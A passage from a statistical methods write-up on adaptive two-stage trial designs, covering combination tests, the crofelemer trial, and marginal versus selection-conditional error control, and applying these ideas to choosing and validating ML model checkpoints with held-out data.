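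The choice of dose can't use stage 2 data, and Burnett and Jennison stress that the investigators must define the options in advance. The weights can't depend on the results either. Suppose there is only one dose, it has no effect, and an analyst sets the weights after seeing both scores. If both scores are positive, the most favourable weights give a combined score of $\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$. If only one is positive, the analyst can put all the weight on it. The combined score then exceeds 1.96 in 6.2% of trials instead of 2.5%.

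Graf and colleagues found the same 6.2% for investigators who pick the stage 2 sample size after seeing stage 1. The figures match because the sample sizes in a pooled test determine how much each stage counts. Fixing the weights removes that dependence. The investigators can then enlarge stage 2 after seeing stage 1, because the stage 2 score of a useless dose is standard normal at any sample size. They still can't keep adding patients until the stage 2 result looks good, because that would invalidate the stage 2 p-value. When the sample sizes change, the fixed weights also no longer match the information in each stage. If a trial planned two equal stages and then made the second four times as large as the first, the fixed weights would waste 10% of the information.

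Dropping stage 1 from the analysis when the two stages disagree amounts to changing its weight to zero. Chen and Huang calculated how much stricter a pooled test must be to allow for this when stage 1 supplies 30% of the information. In one strategy, investigators use stage 1 only if the hazard ratios in the two stages (the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on the control) differ by less than a factor of 1.1. To keep the false-positive rate at 2.5%, they would have to test at the 1.83% level if they always pick the winning dose, and at the 2.04% level even if they choose the dose by coin toss.

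### When early patients are still being followed

Survival data can violate the condition on the stage 2 p-value if the investigators assign deaths to stages by date instead of by patient. Suppose dose 1 happened to go to patients whose tumours were likely to shrink, and the investigators chose it because their tumours shrank. Counting those patients' later survival in stage 2 would tend to make the stage 2 p-value too small even if the drug were useless.

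Guo and colleagues credit Bauer and Posch (2004) with first pointing out this problem, for changes to the sample size. The usual fix, from papers published in 2011, is *patient-wise separation*, which assigns each patient's whole follow-up to the stage in which they enrolled. "Everything seen in stage 1" can then include deaths that happen years after the choice, and the proof still works because the stage 2 patients are different people.

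*Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian Optimization* (Richter, Friede and Rahnenführer, 2021) points out that the stage 1 p-value may not exist yet when the investigators choose a dose. They then choose using whatever early measures they have and calculate the p-value later. Testing the joint hypothesis also requires following the patients on the dropped dose.

In the trial that Guo and colleagues simulated, the data for choosing a dose ended at month 8, but the decision came at month 10. Patients who joined between those months count as stage 2 because their results played no part in the choice. The analysis leaves out any of them who received the dropped dose.

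According to Guo and colleagues, earlier versions of patient-wise separation allowed only one test after the choice. Their October 2026 paper adds an interim test of each hypothesis, so a trial can stop early if the drug clearly works. For a single dose's hypothesis, the interim and final thresholds depend on the correlation between its two combined scores, which depends on how the deaths at each look are split between early and late patients. The correlation isn't enough to set thresholds for the joint hypothesis, because its two combined scores don't follow a joint normal distribution. Guo and colleagues start from the single-dose thresholds, compute the joint test's false-positive rate by numerical integration, and make the final threshold stricter if the rate exceeds 2.5%, which it never did in their simulated trials. Two proposals from 2023 had instead based their thresholds on the overall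 information fraction, which is correct for an ordinary survival test but not for combined scores.

Each simulated trial had 450 patients, 150 of whom joined in stage 1, with survival tests after 220 and 300 deaths. The false-positive rate was 2.3–2.4% when neither dose worked. When both doses were equally effective, power was 83–92%, 8–10 percentage points higher than in a design that discarded the stage 1 patients. The gain was about 5 points when only the higher dose worked.

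The weights in such a trial have to come from a forecast of how many deaths will occur in each group. Guo and colleagues also simulated a bad forecast, which predicted 64 stage 1 deaths by the interim test when about 75 occurred. The false-positive rate was still 2.4%, and power changed by less than 0.3 points.

### The crofelemer trial

Crofelemer is a treatment for diarrhoea in people with HIV. Its main trial, ADVENT, compared three doses with a placebo in stage 1, with about 50 patients per group. An independent committee then chose the lowest dose, 125 mg twice a day, and stage 2 randomized 92 new patients to that dose and 88 to placebo. Kammerman assessed the trial for the FDA in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*.

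The sponsor used a combination test with closed testing, and tested the joint hypotheses by Simes' method, which sorts the $m$ p-values in a joint hypothesis from smallest to largest, multiplies the $i$-th by $m/i$, and takes the smallest result. The stage 1 p-values were 0.0019 for 125 mg, 0.0563 for 250 mg and 0.0024 for 500 mg, and the stage 2 p-value for 125 mg was 0.169. The table shows the test recalculated from these figures, with squared weights equal to each stage's share of the 274 patients who took 125 mg or placebo.

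| Doses in the hypothesis | Stage 1 p-value | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 125 mg | 0.0019 | 0.0067 |
| 125 and 500 mg | 0.0024 | 0.0076 |
| 125 and 250 mg | 0.0038 | 0.0096 |
| All three | 0.0036 | 0.0094 |

Closed testing requires rejecting all four hypotheses, so the overall p-value is the largest of their p-values, 0.0096. This is the figure Kammerman reports. The hypothesis with all three doses is not the hardest to reject, because the 500 mg dose also did well and Simes' method takes that into account.

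The match suggests that the sponsor based the weights on the patients who actually enrolled. The planned numbers, 50 per group in stage 1 and 75 in stage 2, would have given 0.0075. Strictly, the sponsor should have fixed the weights beforehand. However, the protocol did not allow the interim results to change the sample size, so using actual enrollment probably did no harm, and here it made the result slightly weaker.

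The committee chose the dose using a faulty interim analysis. The statistician who prepared it included three run-in days that the protocol excluded, and used only the patients' diaries to identify those who had taken other diarrhoea drugs. The committee saw an advantage over placebo of 8 percentage points for 125 mg, 1 for 250 mg and 5 for 500 mg. It considered none of these clinically meaningful but followed the protocol's rule and kept the best dose, 125 mg. In the corrected data, the advantage of 125 mg in stage 1 was 18 points. The mistake didn't invalidate the test, since any choice based on stage 1 is allowed, but Kammerman notes that a rule for stopping a hopeless trial might have ended this one needlessly.

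The 125 mg dose had a smaller advantage over placebo in stage 2 than in stage 1. Response rates were 20.5% on 125 mg and 2.0% on placebo in stage 1, and 16.3% and 11.4% in stage 2. The sponsor attributed the difference between stages to how ill the placebo patients were at the start, but Kammerman found that two patients with extreme values might account for that imbalance. Kammerman accepted the overall p-value and saw no sign that knowledge of the interim results had biased stage 2 in the drug's favour, but called the statistical evidence "modest".

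FDA approved the drug based on this trial, according to the manufacturer's Mytesi page, *The ADVENT Clinical Trial*. According to Pink Sheet's trade-press report, *Fulyzaq Review Shows FDA Adapting Smoothly To Adaptive Trial Design*, enrolling the two stages separately gave FDA confidence that the effect appeared in two populations. That confidence is hard to reconcile with a stage 2 p-value of 0.169. A combination test can reject the null hypothesis even when most of the evidence comes from the stage used to choose the dose, so a reader who wants independent confirmation has to look at stage 2 separately.

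### Is the test too conservative?

Chen and colleagues call the conventional test "overly conservative" because it assumes that the investigators pick the winner with certainty, when the true probability may be only 50–65%. They propose replacing Dunnett's p-value with a weighted average:

$$p_1 = w\,[1 - \Phi_2(z, z; 0.5)] + (1-w)\,\Phi_2(-z, -z; 0.5),$$

where $z$ is the chosen dose's stage 1 score. In the worked example, $w = 0.65$ would lower the joint stage 1 p-value from 0.041 to 0.028 and the combined p-value from 0.011 to 0.008. This formula relies on the same shortcut as their pooled test, so it also slightly understates the false-positive rate when $w$ is between 0.5 and 1. It also makes the selection rule binding, since Chen and colleagues assume that the investigators strictly follow criteria set in advance.

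Their criticism applies most directly to the version of the test they use for comparison. In that version, they enter only the chosen dose's score into Dunnett's formula, as if it were always the higher one. They leave out the dropped dose because its patients may have different follow-up and treatment, which would make their survival data unreliable. The full closed test uses both scores, whichever dose was ahead. If the dropped dose did better, its higher score helps reject the joint hypothesis.

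The full test is still somewhat conservative. If stage 1 supplies 20% of the information and the investigators choose by coin toss, a direct calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 1.9% for the full test and 1.7% for the version that Chen and colleagues criticize. Both rates reach 2.5% if the investigators always pick the winner.

The choice of significance level has a moderate effect on sample size. Chen and Huang describe a hypothetical trial that needs about 510 deaths for 90% power at the 2.5% level. If stage 1 supplied 20% of the information in such a trial, testing the pooled data at the 1.75% level, calculated earlier for investigators who always pick the winner, would require about 48 more deaths. Testing at the 2.1% level for $w = 0.65$ would require about 23 more. Investigators who committed to a selection rule and an estimate of $w$ would therefore need about 4% fewer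 deaths in total. Ratta and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which combination tests can be conservative and methods that model the correlations directly can be more efficient if the investigators can specify those correlations reliably.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Hampson and Jennison, who compared six ways of analysing a trial with five doses, based on a migraine study. They also calculated the highest power any valid test could achieve, or an upper bound on it. The inverse normal test with Dunnett's method had an efficiency of 98–100% in all sixteen scenarios, so an ideal test would have needed at most about 2% fewer patients. A test that ignored the stage 1 data had an efficiency of 90–97% with 28 patients per group in stage 1 and 140 in stage 2, and 82–89% with 56 per group in stage 1 and 112 in stage 2.

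The choice of test affected power. When only one of the five doses worked and stage 1 was small, Fisher's multiplication rule and the inverse normal test with Simes' method both had less power than a test that ignored the stage 1 data. Hampson and Jennison also estimate that, after the correction for selection, a stage 1 patient on the chosen dose or the control typically counts for 50–70% as much as a stage 2 patient.

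However, their simulated investigators always kept the dose with the best stage 1 results on the final outcome, and Chen and colleagues don't object to the test in that case. Guo and colleagues' simulations come closer to the disputed case, because one of their selection rules used only tumour response, which had a correlation of about 0.55 with survival. The false-positive rate under that rule was 2.3%, only slightly below the allowed rate. At the weaker correlation of 0.3 that Chen and colleagues assume, it would probably be further below.

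The dispute hardly matters for a developer who chooses a checkpoint and tests it on the same scores, because the chosen checkpoint is always the stage 1 winner and the rejected checkpoints' scores are already available to test the joint hypotheses.

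## Choosing which error rate to control

The closed combination test limits the false positive rate to 2.5% across all repetitions of a trial, including those in which the investigators would have kept a different dose. Someone deciding whether to approve the chosen dose may instead want to know how often a useless dose passes the test, counting only the trials that choose it, and that rate can be much higher than 2.5%.

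### Two ways of counting false positives

The *marginal* family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive, averaged over every selection the trial might have made. The *selection-conditional* error rate is the same probability among only those repetitions in which the investigators kept the same arm or set of arms. Gao, Ye and Zhao (2026), in *On marginal and conditional error in adaptive clinical trials*, connect the two by the law of total probability. If $S$ is the set of arms kept, then

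$$\text{FWER} = \sum_s P(S=s)\,\text{FWER}(s) \;\le\; \max_s \text{FWER}(s),$$

where $\text{FWER}(s)$ is the conditional rate when the investigators keep the set $s$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the marginal rate is a weighted average of the conditional rates. If every conditional rate is within the limit, the average must be too.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the average can be small even when one of the rates is large. In Gao and colleagues' example, one selection happens 99% of the time and has an error rate of 4%, while another happens 1% of the time and has an error rate of 50%. The marginal rate is $0.99 \times 0.04 + 0.01 \times 0.50 = 4.46\%$. The test meets a 5% limit, although half of the trials that make the rare selection end in a false positive.

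The probability that a particular declared improvement is false also depends on how many of the candidates really work, so neither rate measures it. The selection-conditional rate also differs from the *conditional error function*, an older tool for redesigning trials midway. That function gives the chance of a false positive under the original plan, given the interim data. A redesign that keeps this chance no higher than it was under the original plan preserves the marginal rate but generally not the selection-conditional one.

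### Five treatments, one of which works

Gao and colleagues simulated a trial with five treatments and a control. Stage 1 has 100 participants per group. The investigators keep the treatment with the best average outcome, then enrol 100 new participants on it and 100 in a new control group. In units of the outcome's standard deviation, the true effects are 0.25 for treatment 1, zero for treatments 2, 3 and 4, and a slightly harmful −0.02 for treatment 5. The nominal one-sided level is 5%, and each figure comes from two million simulated trials.

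They compared three tests. The first is the closed combination test with Dunnett's method and equal weights. The second, the *selective Gaussian test*, pools data from both stages and corrects for the treatment having been selected as the best in stage 1. The third uses only data from the new participants in stage 2.

| | Closed combination | Selective Gaussian | Stage 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal error | 0.98% | 0.51% | 0.51% |
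| Error when the trial keeps a zero-effect treatment | 9.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Error when it keeps the harmful treatment | 7.3% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Power when it keeps treatment 1 | 67.6% | 70.9% | 54.8% |
| Chance of keeping treatment 1 and declaring it better | 60.3% | 63.3% | 48.9% |
| Marginal error if all five effects are zero | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The closed test has a marginal error rate below 1% because the investigators keep treatment 1 in 89.2% of trials, and declaring treatment 1 better is never a false positive. They keep a zero-effect treatment in 8.8% of trials and the harmful one in 2.0%. The error rates in those two cases are 9.4% and 7.3%, and weighting them by how often each case occurs gives just under 1%.

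The conditional rate is high because a useless treatment needs a lot of luck to beat treatment 1 and be chosen. Dunnett's method allows only for the smaller amount of luck needed to be the best of five useless treatments. If all five effects are zero, the treatments are interchangeable, so all the conditional rates equal the marginal rate of 5%. The two criteria therefore differ when some treatments work and others don't. A stronger treatment 1 would increase the difference, but a useless treatment would then be chosen less often.

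The 9.4% can sound worse than it is, because the figures in the table imply that only about 1.6% of the improvements the closed test declares in this simulation are false. The share is 0.8% for the selective test and 1.0% for the stage-2-only test. These percentages hold only for the true effects simulated here. If none of the five treatments worked, every declared improvement would be false, whichever test the investigators used.

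In a second simulation the investigators keep the two best-performing treatments. At least one of the two always has zero effect, so the marginal error rates are higher, at 4.5% for the closed test, 4.4% for the selective test and 4.3% for stage 2 alone. When the investigators keep treatment 1 and one zero-effect treatment, all three tests have error rates below 5%. When they keep two zero-effect treatments, which happens in only 1.6% of trials, the error rate is 6.8% for the closed test and 4.7% for the other two. When they keep treatment 1, the power to detect it is 58% for the closed test, 66% for the selective test and 44% for stage 2 alone.

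In both simulations, the selective test gives the stronger guarantee and also has the most power. Gao and colleagues call this perhaps surprising and don't claim that it holds in general.

### How the selective test works

The test builds on one that Sampson and Sill published in 2005 for trials that drop the losing treatments. The version below is for two equal stages and one chosen arm. Let $Z_{1j}$ and $Z_{2j}$ be the chosen arm's normal scores in stages 1 and 2, and let $Z_{1k}$ be the runner-up's stage 1 score.

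1. Pool the two scores: $W = (Z_{1j} + Z_{2j})/\sqrt{2}$. For a zero-effect arm fixed in advance, $W$ would be standard normal.
2. Hold fixed everything in the data that is independent of $W$, and ask how much lower $W$ could have been with the arm still winning stage 1. Lowering $W$ by an amount $d$ lowers the arm's own stage 1 score by $d/\sqrt{2}$. It lowers each rival's score by half as much, because they share a control group. The arm's lead therefore shrinks by $d/(2\sqrt{2})$.
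3. Find the value of $W$ at which the lead disappears: $L = W - 2\sqrt{2}\,(Z_{1j} - Z_{1k})$. Below $L$, the investigators would have chosen another arm, and nobody would be testing this one.
4. Compare $W$ with a standard normal distribution cut off below at $L$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 - \Phi(W)}{1 - \Phi(L)}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary pooled p-value. The denominator is the probability that a useless arm would score high enough to be chosen, given the parts of the data held fixed. Dividing by this probability removes the advantage the arm gained from being chosen for its high score.

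In the worked example from the previous section, dose 1 scores 2.0 in stage 1 and 1.5 in stage 2, so $W = 2.47$. To show how the correction behaves, the table varies only the stage 1 score of dose 2, the dose the investigators dropped.

| Stage 1 score of dose 2 | Lead of dose 1 | Cut-off $L$ | Selective p-value | Closed combination p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 3.0 | −6.01 | 0.0067 | 0.011 |
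| 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.07 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.19 | 0.47 | 0.011 |

If dose 1 wins easily, the selective test makes no correction, and its p-value equals that of an ordinary pooled test. The closed test corrects for two doses however large the lead, since the joint p-value depends only on the higher stage 1 score. This probably explains most of the selective test's extra power in the simulations, where treatment 1 often won easily and the closed test corrected for five treatments.

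A narrow win has the opposite effect. With a lead of 0.1, dose 1 goes from clear success to a p-value of 0.47, and a strong second stage hardly helps. If dose 1 had scored 5 in stage 2, that stage alone would give a p-value of about 0.0000003, but the selective p-value would still be 0.24. This happens because step 2 also holds fixed the difference between the arm's two stage scores. A lower $W$ therefore means a worse stage 1 as well as a worse stage 2, and a narrow winner would not have been selected if its stage 1 score had been even slightly lower. Gao and colleagues warn that conditioning on more information than the selection used can waste power, and this is an extreme case. Other selective tests that hold less fixed can keep the stage 2 evidence, but they are harder to compute.

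The simulations also assume a known variance, a fixed stage 2 sample size, and the same outcome for selection and testing. Researchers have built conditional tests for other designs one at a time. According to Gao and colleagues, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) covered designs that select on a short-term yes-or-no outcome and test on a long-term one. Sato and colleagues (2026) covered designs that select on an outcome like tumour response and then test survival, and also reported more power than a combination test.

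### The case for each rate

Gao and colleagues favour the conditional rate because the final decision usually concerns only the selected hypothesis. Knowing that the trial would probably have chosen treatment 1, for which no false positive was possible, is of little use to a regulator deciding on treatment 3. They present this as their own position rather than an established principle.

*Conditional Inference for Secondary Outcomes* (2025) makes a similar argument about a different kind of selection. Researchers often analyse secondary outcomes only if the primary outcome was significant, or report results from a trial that stopped early. Even after adjustment for multiple tests, a confidence interval may not have its stated coverage among the trials selected in these ways. Applied to SPRINT, a trial of blood pressure treatment, the paper's conditional method gave more conservative intervals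 than the published ones.

Averaging over a whole family can also reduce power. *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers* (2025) points out that methods that protect every possible selection at once can be conservative, because the analyst needs the guarantee for only one of them. The alternative is to use conditional methods, but the same paper notes that these depend crucially on how the data arose, the test statistic and how the selection worked.

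Marginal control limits false approvals over a long series of trials, whichever doses the trials selected, so it suits anyone who cares about the overall rate, such as a regulator who reviews hundreds of trials. Gao and colleagues also cite Goeman and Solari (2024), who show that a suitable unconditional method can outperform a conditional one when the aim is inference about the whole family of hypotheses. Conditional methods can become unstable after rare selections, and their confidence intervals can be very wide or even infinite.

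Controlling the marginal rate also leaves investigators free to use their judgement. To calculate a selective p-value, an analyst has to know what the investigators would have chosen if the data had been different. This would have been a problem in the crofelemer trial. An analyst running a selective test on the corrected data would have had to assume that the committee chose from those data, but the committee had seen only the faulty interim figures.

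### What regulators ask for

Regulators currently ask for marginal control. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines the type I error probability as the maximum chance of rejecting the null hypothesis across all situations where it is true. This maximum covers different true effects, not different selections. For repeated looks at the data, the guidance specifies controlling the trial's overall error probability at 2.5%.

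The draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), from ICH, the international council that writes common guidelines for drug regulators, takes the same approach. It describes the usual practice as limiting false positive conclusions "within a trial". Gao and colleagues observe that neither document discusses selection-conditional error.

Both documents also lean towards tests that remain valid when the selection rule isn't followed. FDA wants the rule written down in advance, but accepts that a monitoring committee may depart from it if the plan allows for this and the test doesn't rely on strict adherence. ICH goes further and generally recommends such tests. Its example is a trial in which one of two doses is to be chosen on efficacy, but the higher dose turns out to have an unexpected safety problem. If a test requires strict adherence, the protocol should document why adherence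 matters. The selective Gaussian test requires it, while the closed combination test and the stage-2-only test do not.

A trial can use a more lenient threshold for success if its sponsor commits to stopping whenever early results are poor. If the sponsor carries on regardless, FDA will likely conclude that the trial failed to provide evidence of efficacy, whatever the final result. A developer who used a selective test and then broke the selection rule might face a similar conclusion.

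A significant result is not sufficient under either guideline. ICH also asks for treatment effect estimates with little or no bias, and says that anyone interpreting the trial should consider differences between the stages. So a good first stage followed by a weak second one, as with crofelemer, would still draw attention under a marginal criterion.

E20 still appears to be a draft. ICH endorsed the text for consultation on 25 June 2025, and EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* passes the responses to the expert group writing the final version. FDA's listing, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marks the September 2025 US edition "Not for implementation". At its June 2026 assembly, ICH adopted only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation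 of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. ICH scheduled its next assembly for 17 and 18 November, and on 19 November it announced that it had adopted a stability testing guideline, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. It's unclear whether that assembly also changed the status of E20.

### One shipped checkpoint

A developer who ships one checkpoint has good reason to care about the conditional rate. Users get only that checkpoint, so fewer mistakes on others the developer might have chosen don't help them. The marginal rate suits other questions, such as how often a team that repeats the same selection every week will announce a false improvement over the years.

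The choice of criterion matters more when only some of the checkpoints are real improvements. A false positive then requires a useless checkpoint to beat a good one, and the closed test's conditional rate can be well above its nominal level. A training run that improves for a while and then deteriorates could easily produce such a mixture of checkpoints. If all the checkpoints are about as good as the incumbent, the two rates should be similar, as they were in the simulation with five useless treatments.

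Checkpoint selection has an advantage over dose selection here because a computer can make the choice. A rule such as "keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on these 500 items" gives a definite answer for any set of scores, so an analyst can work out which scores would have led to the same choice. The developer has to fix the candidates, items, grader and tie-breaking rule before looking at the scores. People can still use their judgement earlier, for instance to exclude checkpoints for reasons unrelated to their scores.

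The factor $2\sqrt{2}$ in the cut-off has to change, because checkpoints answer the same items and the stages may differ in size. If the scores of the top two checkpoints against the incumbent have correlation $r$ and equal standard errors, and stage 1 supplies a share $s$ of the information, the cut-off becomes

$$L = W - \frac{Z_{1j} - Z_{1k}}{\sqrt{s}\,(1-r)}.$$

With more than two checkpoints, the analyst calculates this for each rival and uses the highest value. For equal stages and $r = 0.9$, the factor is about 14 instead of 2.8. Leads between such similar checkpoints also tend to be smaller, but the net correction is still milder, which matches the lower inflation calculated earlier for correlated checkpoints.

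Narrow wins remain a problem. Neighbouring checkpoints often have nearly the same accuracy, and on a few hundred items some will tie exactly. A checkpoint that wins on a tie-break has no lead, so $L = W$ and the selective p-value is 1, however well it does on new items. A developer who expects close results should probably avoid this version of the test.

Many real choices don't follow a rule. An engineer might look at the scores, read some answers, dislike the tone of the top checkpoint and keep the second one. The selective test is unavailable in such cases because nobody can say reliably what the engineer would have done with different scores. Gao and colleagues stress that writing down the reasons for the actual decision doesn't establish this either. The closed combination test still controls the marginal rate if the developer planned it beforehand. To also control the conditional rate,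 the developer can test the chosen checkpoint using only fresh items, as long as the results on those items are independent of everything that influenced the choice.

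## Deciding whether selection data may be pooled with held-out data

Testing the chosen checkpoint only on fresh items is safe, but Gao and colleagues' simulations showed that it wastes power. Adding the selection data back requires both a correction for the choice and the assumption that the two stages measure the same effect. Investigators design drug trials so that this assumption is roughly true, but a developer's short evaluation and final evaluation may measure different things.

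### What the combined test rejects

Let $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$ be the chosen arm's true advantage over the control in stages 1 and 2. If the two are equal, evidence from either stage counts against the same null hypothesis. If they can differ, the combination test controls false positives only for the hypothesis that there is no effect in either stage, $\theta^{(1)} \le 0$ and $\theta^{(2)} \le 0$. This is because the proof given earlier requires the stage 1 score to be standard normal or lower, and a real advantage in stage 1 breaks that condition even if the arm has no advantage in stage 2. Rejecting the combined hypothesis therefore shows only that the arm was better than the control in at least one stage.

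Stage 1 alone can produce the rejection. Suppose the chosen checkpoint has a normal score of 4.0 on the selection items and 0 on the held-out items. With equal weights, these combine to $(4.0 + 0)/\sqrt{2} = 2.83$, which gives a p-value of 0.002. The test would reject even with a held-out score of −1.2, even though that score suggests the checkpoint got worse.

Correcting for a choice between two arms hardly changes this. It lowers the stage 1 score from 4.0 to 3.84 and the combined score to 2.71. The drop is small because the correction removes only luck, and little of a 4.0 score is luck. Giving stage 1 less weight helps more. When the held-out score is 0, a stage 1 score above 2.8 is enough with equal weights, but it has to exceed 4.4 if stage 1 supplies only 20% of the information.

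The equal-weight test can reject even when the result on the selection items isn't extreme. If a checkpoint has a real advantage on those items that gives it an average z-score of 3, but no advantage on held-out items, the test rejects 56% of the time.

A developer who says an improvement transfers to held-out behaviour is claiming that $\theta^{(2)} > 0$. Only the held-out data bear on that claim, so their p-value must be at most 0.025 by itself. To claim an improvement on both measures, the developer must reject a separate null hypothesis for each.

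### Which outcome the stage 1 p-value concerns

In a dose trial, investigators use tumour shrinkage to choose the dose, but they calculate the stage 1 p-value from the early patients' survival. If shrinkage were unrelated to survival, they would choose badly, but their test would still be valid because both of its p-values would be based on survival.

A developer might pick a checkpoint by its reward score and then measure how often users accept the code it writes. The developer could convert the checkpoint's lead in reward into a normal score and combine it with the result on accepted code, but this would test whether the checkpoint earns a higher reward *or* writes more acceptable code, so the checkpoint could pass on reward alone. A reward score or short-evaluation score therefore can't serve as the stage 1 p-value for a different behaviour.

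A strong correlation between the two measures means that the reward score predicts which answers users will accept, but a checkpoint can still gain reward in ways users don't care about, such as writing longer explanations.

The proper counterpart of stage 1 survival would be the rate of accepted code on the tasks used for selection. The developer would have to measure this rate for the chosen checkpoint, and preferably for the rejected ones too, since the full closed test uses every checkpoint's score. If only the chosen checkpoint's rate were available, the developer could enter it in Dunnett's formula as if it were the highest, as Chen and colleagues did with survival.

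It is easier to make the effects equal by design. The developer can collect one pool of items, split it at random before scoring any candidate, and use the same prompts, grader and sampling settings for both parts. If neither part influenced training, both measure the same average effect. The pooled result then supports a claim about items like those in the pool. Claims about anything else need their own held-out data.

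### Three rules for stages that disagree

Even in a trial, the treatment effect may differ slightly between the two stages, for several reasons that Chen and Huang list. The first hospitals to join may not be typical of the later ones, and news that a trial is expanding may attract sicker patients. Stage 1 patients also have longer follow-up, which makes the observed effect larger in stage 1 if the drug takes time to work.

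Random variation can also produce large gaps between the two stages' hazard ratios. If the 510-death trial were repeated many times, with stage 1 supplying 30% of the survival information and the same true effect in both stages, the hazard ratios would differ by a factor of more than 1.1 in 62% of repetitions and more than 1.2 in 35%. The difference would be significant in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level only if the factor reached about 1.46.

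The direction of the gap between stages affects how people read the result. Suppose two trials each have an overall hazard ratio of 0.84, which is just significant. In the first, the ratio is 0.954 in stage 1 and 0.795 in stage 2, so stage 2 alone would succeed (p = 0.015). In the second, the ratios are 0.739 and 0.887, so stage 2 alone would fail (p = 0.129). Regulators typically worry about the second pattern, while the first may concern the sponsor as well.

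Chen and Huang propose three rules for deciding whether to pool:

- The *conservative* rule discards stage 1 if it looks better than stage 2 by more than a cutoff.
- The *aggressive* rule discards stage 1 if it looks worse than stage 2 by more than the cutoff.
- The *neutral* rule discards stage 1 in both cases.

(One displayed formula in the paper has the sign of the gap reversed. The rules and the worked examples use the benefit in stage 1 minus the benefit in stage 2.)

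Each rule gives the drug two ways to succeed, so the significance level has to change. The conservative rule needs little adjustment because it drops stage 1 data only when they would have helped, while the aggressive rule needs a lot because it drops them when they would have hurt. Under the neutral rule with a cutoff of log 1.10 on the log hazard ratio, the adjusted levels are 0.0204 (coin toss) and 0.0183 (always picking the winner), as given earlier. With a cutoff of log 1.20, they are 0.0188 and 0.0160.

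These levels control false positives only when the drug has no effect in either stage. Chen and Huang don't examine a drug that works in only one stage, and they leave statistical power for later work. Both are easy to calculate for a single dose fixed in advance. The table gives the chance of declaring an improvement in their hypothetical trial.

| True hazard ratio | Always pool | Neutral, log 1.10 | Neutral, log 1.20 | Stage 2 only |
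|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 in both stages | 90% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| 0.75 in stage 1, no effect in stage 2 | 16% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| No effect in either stage | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The neutral rule protects fairly well against an effect that doesn't carry over, but gives up most of the benefit of pooling. With the narrower cutoff, its power is only one percentage point higher than with stage 2 alone, because it discards stage 1 in 62% of trials where the effects are identical. A developer who doubts the common effect enough to want such a rule might as well test the held-out data alone.

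A small gap doesn't show that the effects are equal, either. In the second row of the table, where the drug works only in stage 1, a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the difference between the stages in only about a third of trials. So the decision to pool has to depend mainly on how the developer collected the data, not on whether the two results look similar.

### How far a winner's score should fall

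The winner's measured lead is partly luck that doesn't recur on new items, so the lead tends to shrink on held-out data even if the true effect is the same in both stages. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the expected drop. The paper models an LLM system that proposes several changes to itself and keeps the one with the best score, but the arithmetic also applies to choosing among checkpoints.

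Suppose the candidates' true effects vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and each measured effect has independent noise with standard deviation $e$. The winner of $K$ candidates then overstates its own true effect by an average of

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + e^2}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables. It is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

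Take four checkpoints with a true spread of 1 point and independent noise of 1.5 points.

1. The measured effects have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2} = 1.80$ points.
2. On average, the best of the four scores $1.03 \times 1.80 = 1.86$ points above the group's mean.
3. Only $1^2/1.80^2$, or 31%, of the measured variance comes from true differences, so about 0.57 points of the winner's lead is real.
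4. The other 1.3 points are luck and should disappear on held-out items.

If the winner beats the incumbent by 3 points on the selection items, the developer should therefore expect a held-out gain of about 1.7 points, so a fall of 1.3 points is not evidence of failed transfer. With sixteen candidates, the expected fall would be 2.2 points. In Chang and colleagues' split-half comparison of real runs, described earlier, the chosen checkpoint's lead almost vanished even though both halves came from the same evaluation.

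The developer can estimate $e$ from the item-level scores. For two checkpoints of similar accuracy, $e^2$ is approximately half the share of items that only one of them gets right, divided by the number of items. If that share is 9% of 200 items, $e$ is 1.5 points. The spread $\tau$ is harder to estimate from a few candidates. The developer can subtract $e^2$ from the variance of the candidates' measured effects, but the result can easily be negative, in which case no spread is detectable.

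Individual gaps vary a lot around the average. All four candidates face the same incumbent on the same items, so they also share an error, which averages zero on a fresh selection set. If the shared error is as large as each candidate's own, roughly as Hu and Tang found in their runs, and the held-out set has another 200 items, the gap has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. It would have to exceed about 7 points to be clearly larger than selection and noise can explain.

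The formula assumes that the developer keeps the best-measured candidate whatever its score. Many developers keep it only if it also beats the incumbent, which increases the overstatement when most candidates are harmful. Hu and Tang give the example of a single candidate whose true effect is $-e$. Its measured effect is unbiased overall, but when the candidate appears to beat the incumbent, the measurement overstates the true effect by an average of $1.53e$, or 2.3 points if $e$ is 1.5. The formula also doesn't cover selection items that the developer has already used to choose the incumbent. Luck then inflates the incumbent's score on those items, which lowers the measured gain.

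The formula measures the overstatement against the chosen candidate's true effect, which is the right comparison for predicting a held-out result. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish this from the overstatement against the truly best candidate. The two differ by the *regret*, which is how much the developer loses by not choosing the best candidate. In the example, the best of the four checkpoints is on average 1.03 points above the group's mean and the chosen one is 0.57 above it, so the regret is 0.46 points. The score therefore overstates the chosen checkpoint's true effect by 1.3 points, but the best checkpoint's by 0.8.

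Subtracting the expected overstatement gives a better prediction, but it doesn't replace the test. Berman and colleagues warn that corrections for this bias usually make an estimate more variable, sometimes so much that the developer can no longer tell whether the winner beats the existing option. In their simulations, no correction was best in every case, and the uncorrected estimate did best when the candidates differed greatly.

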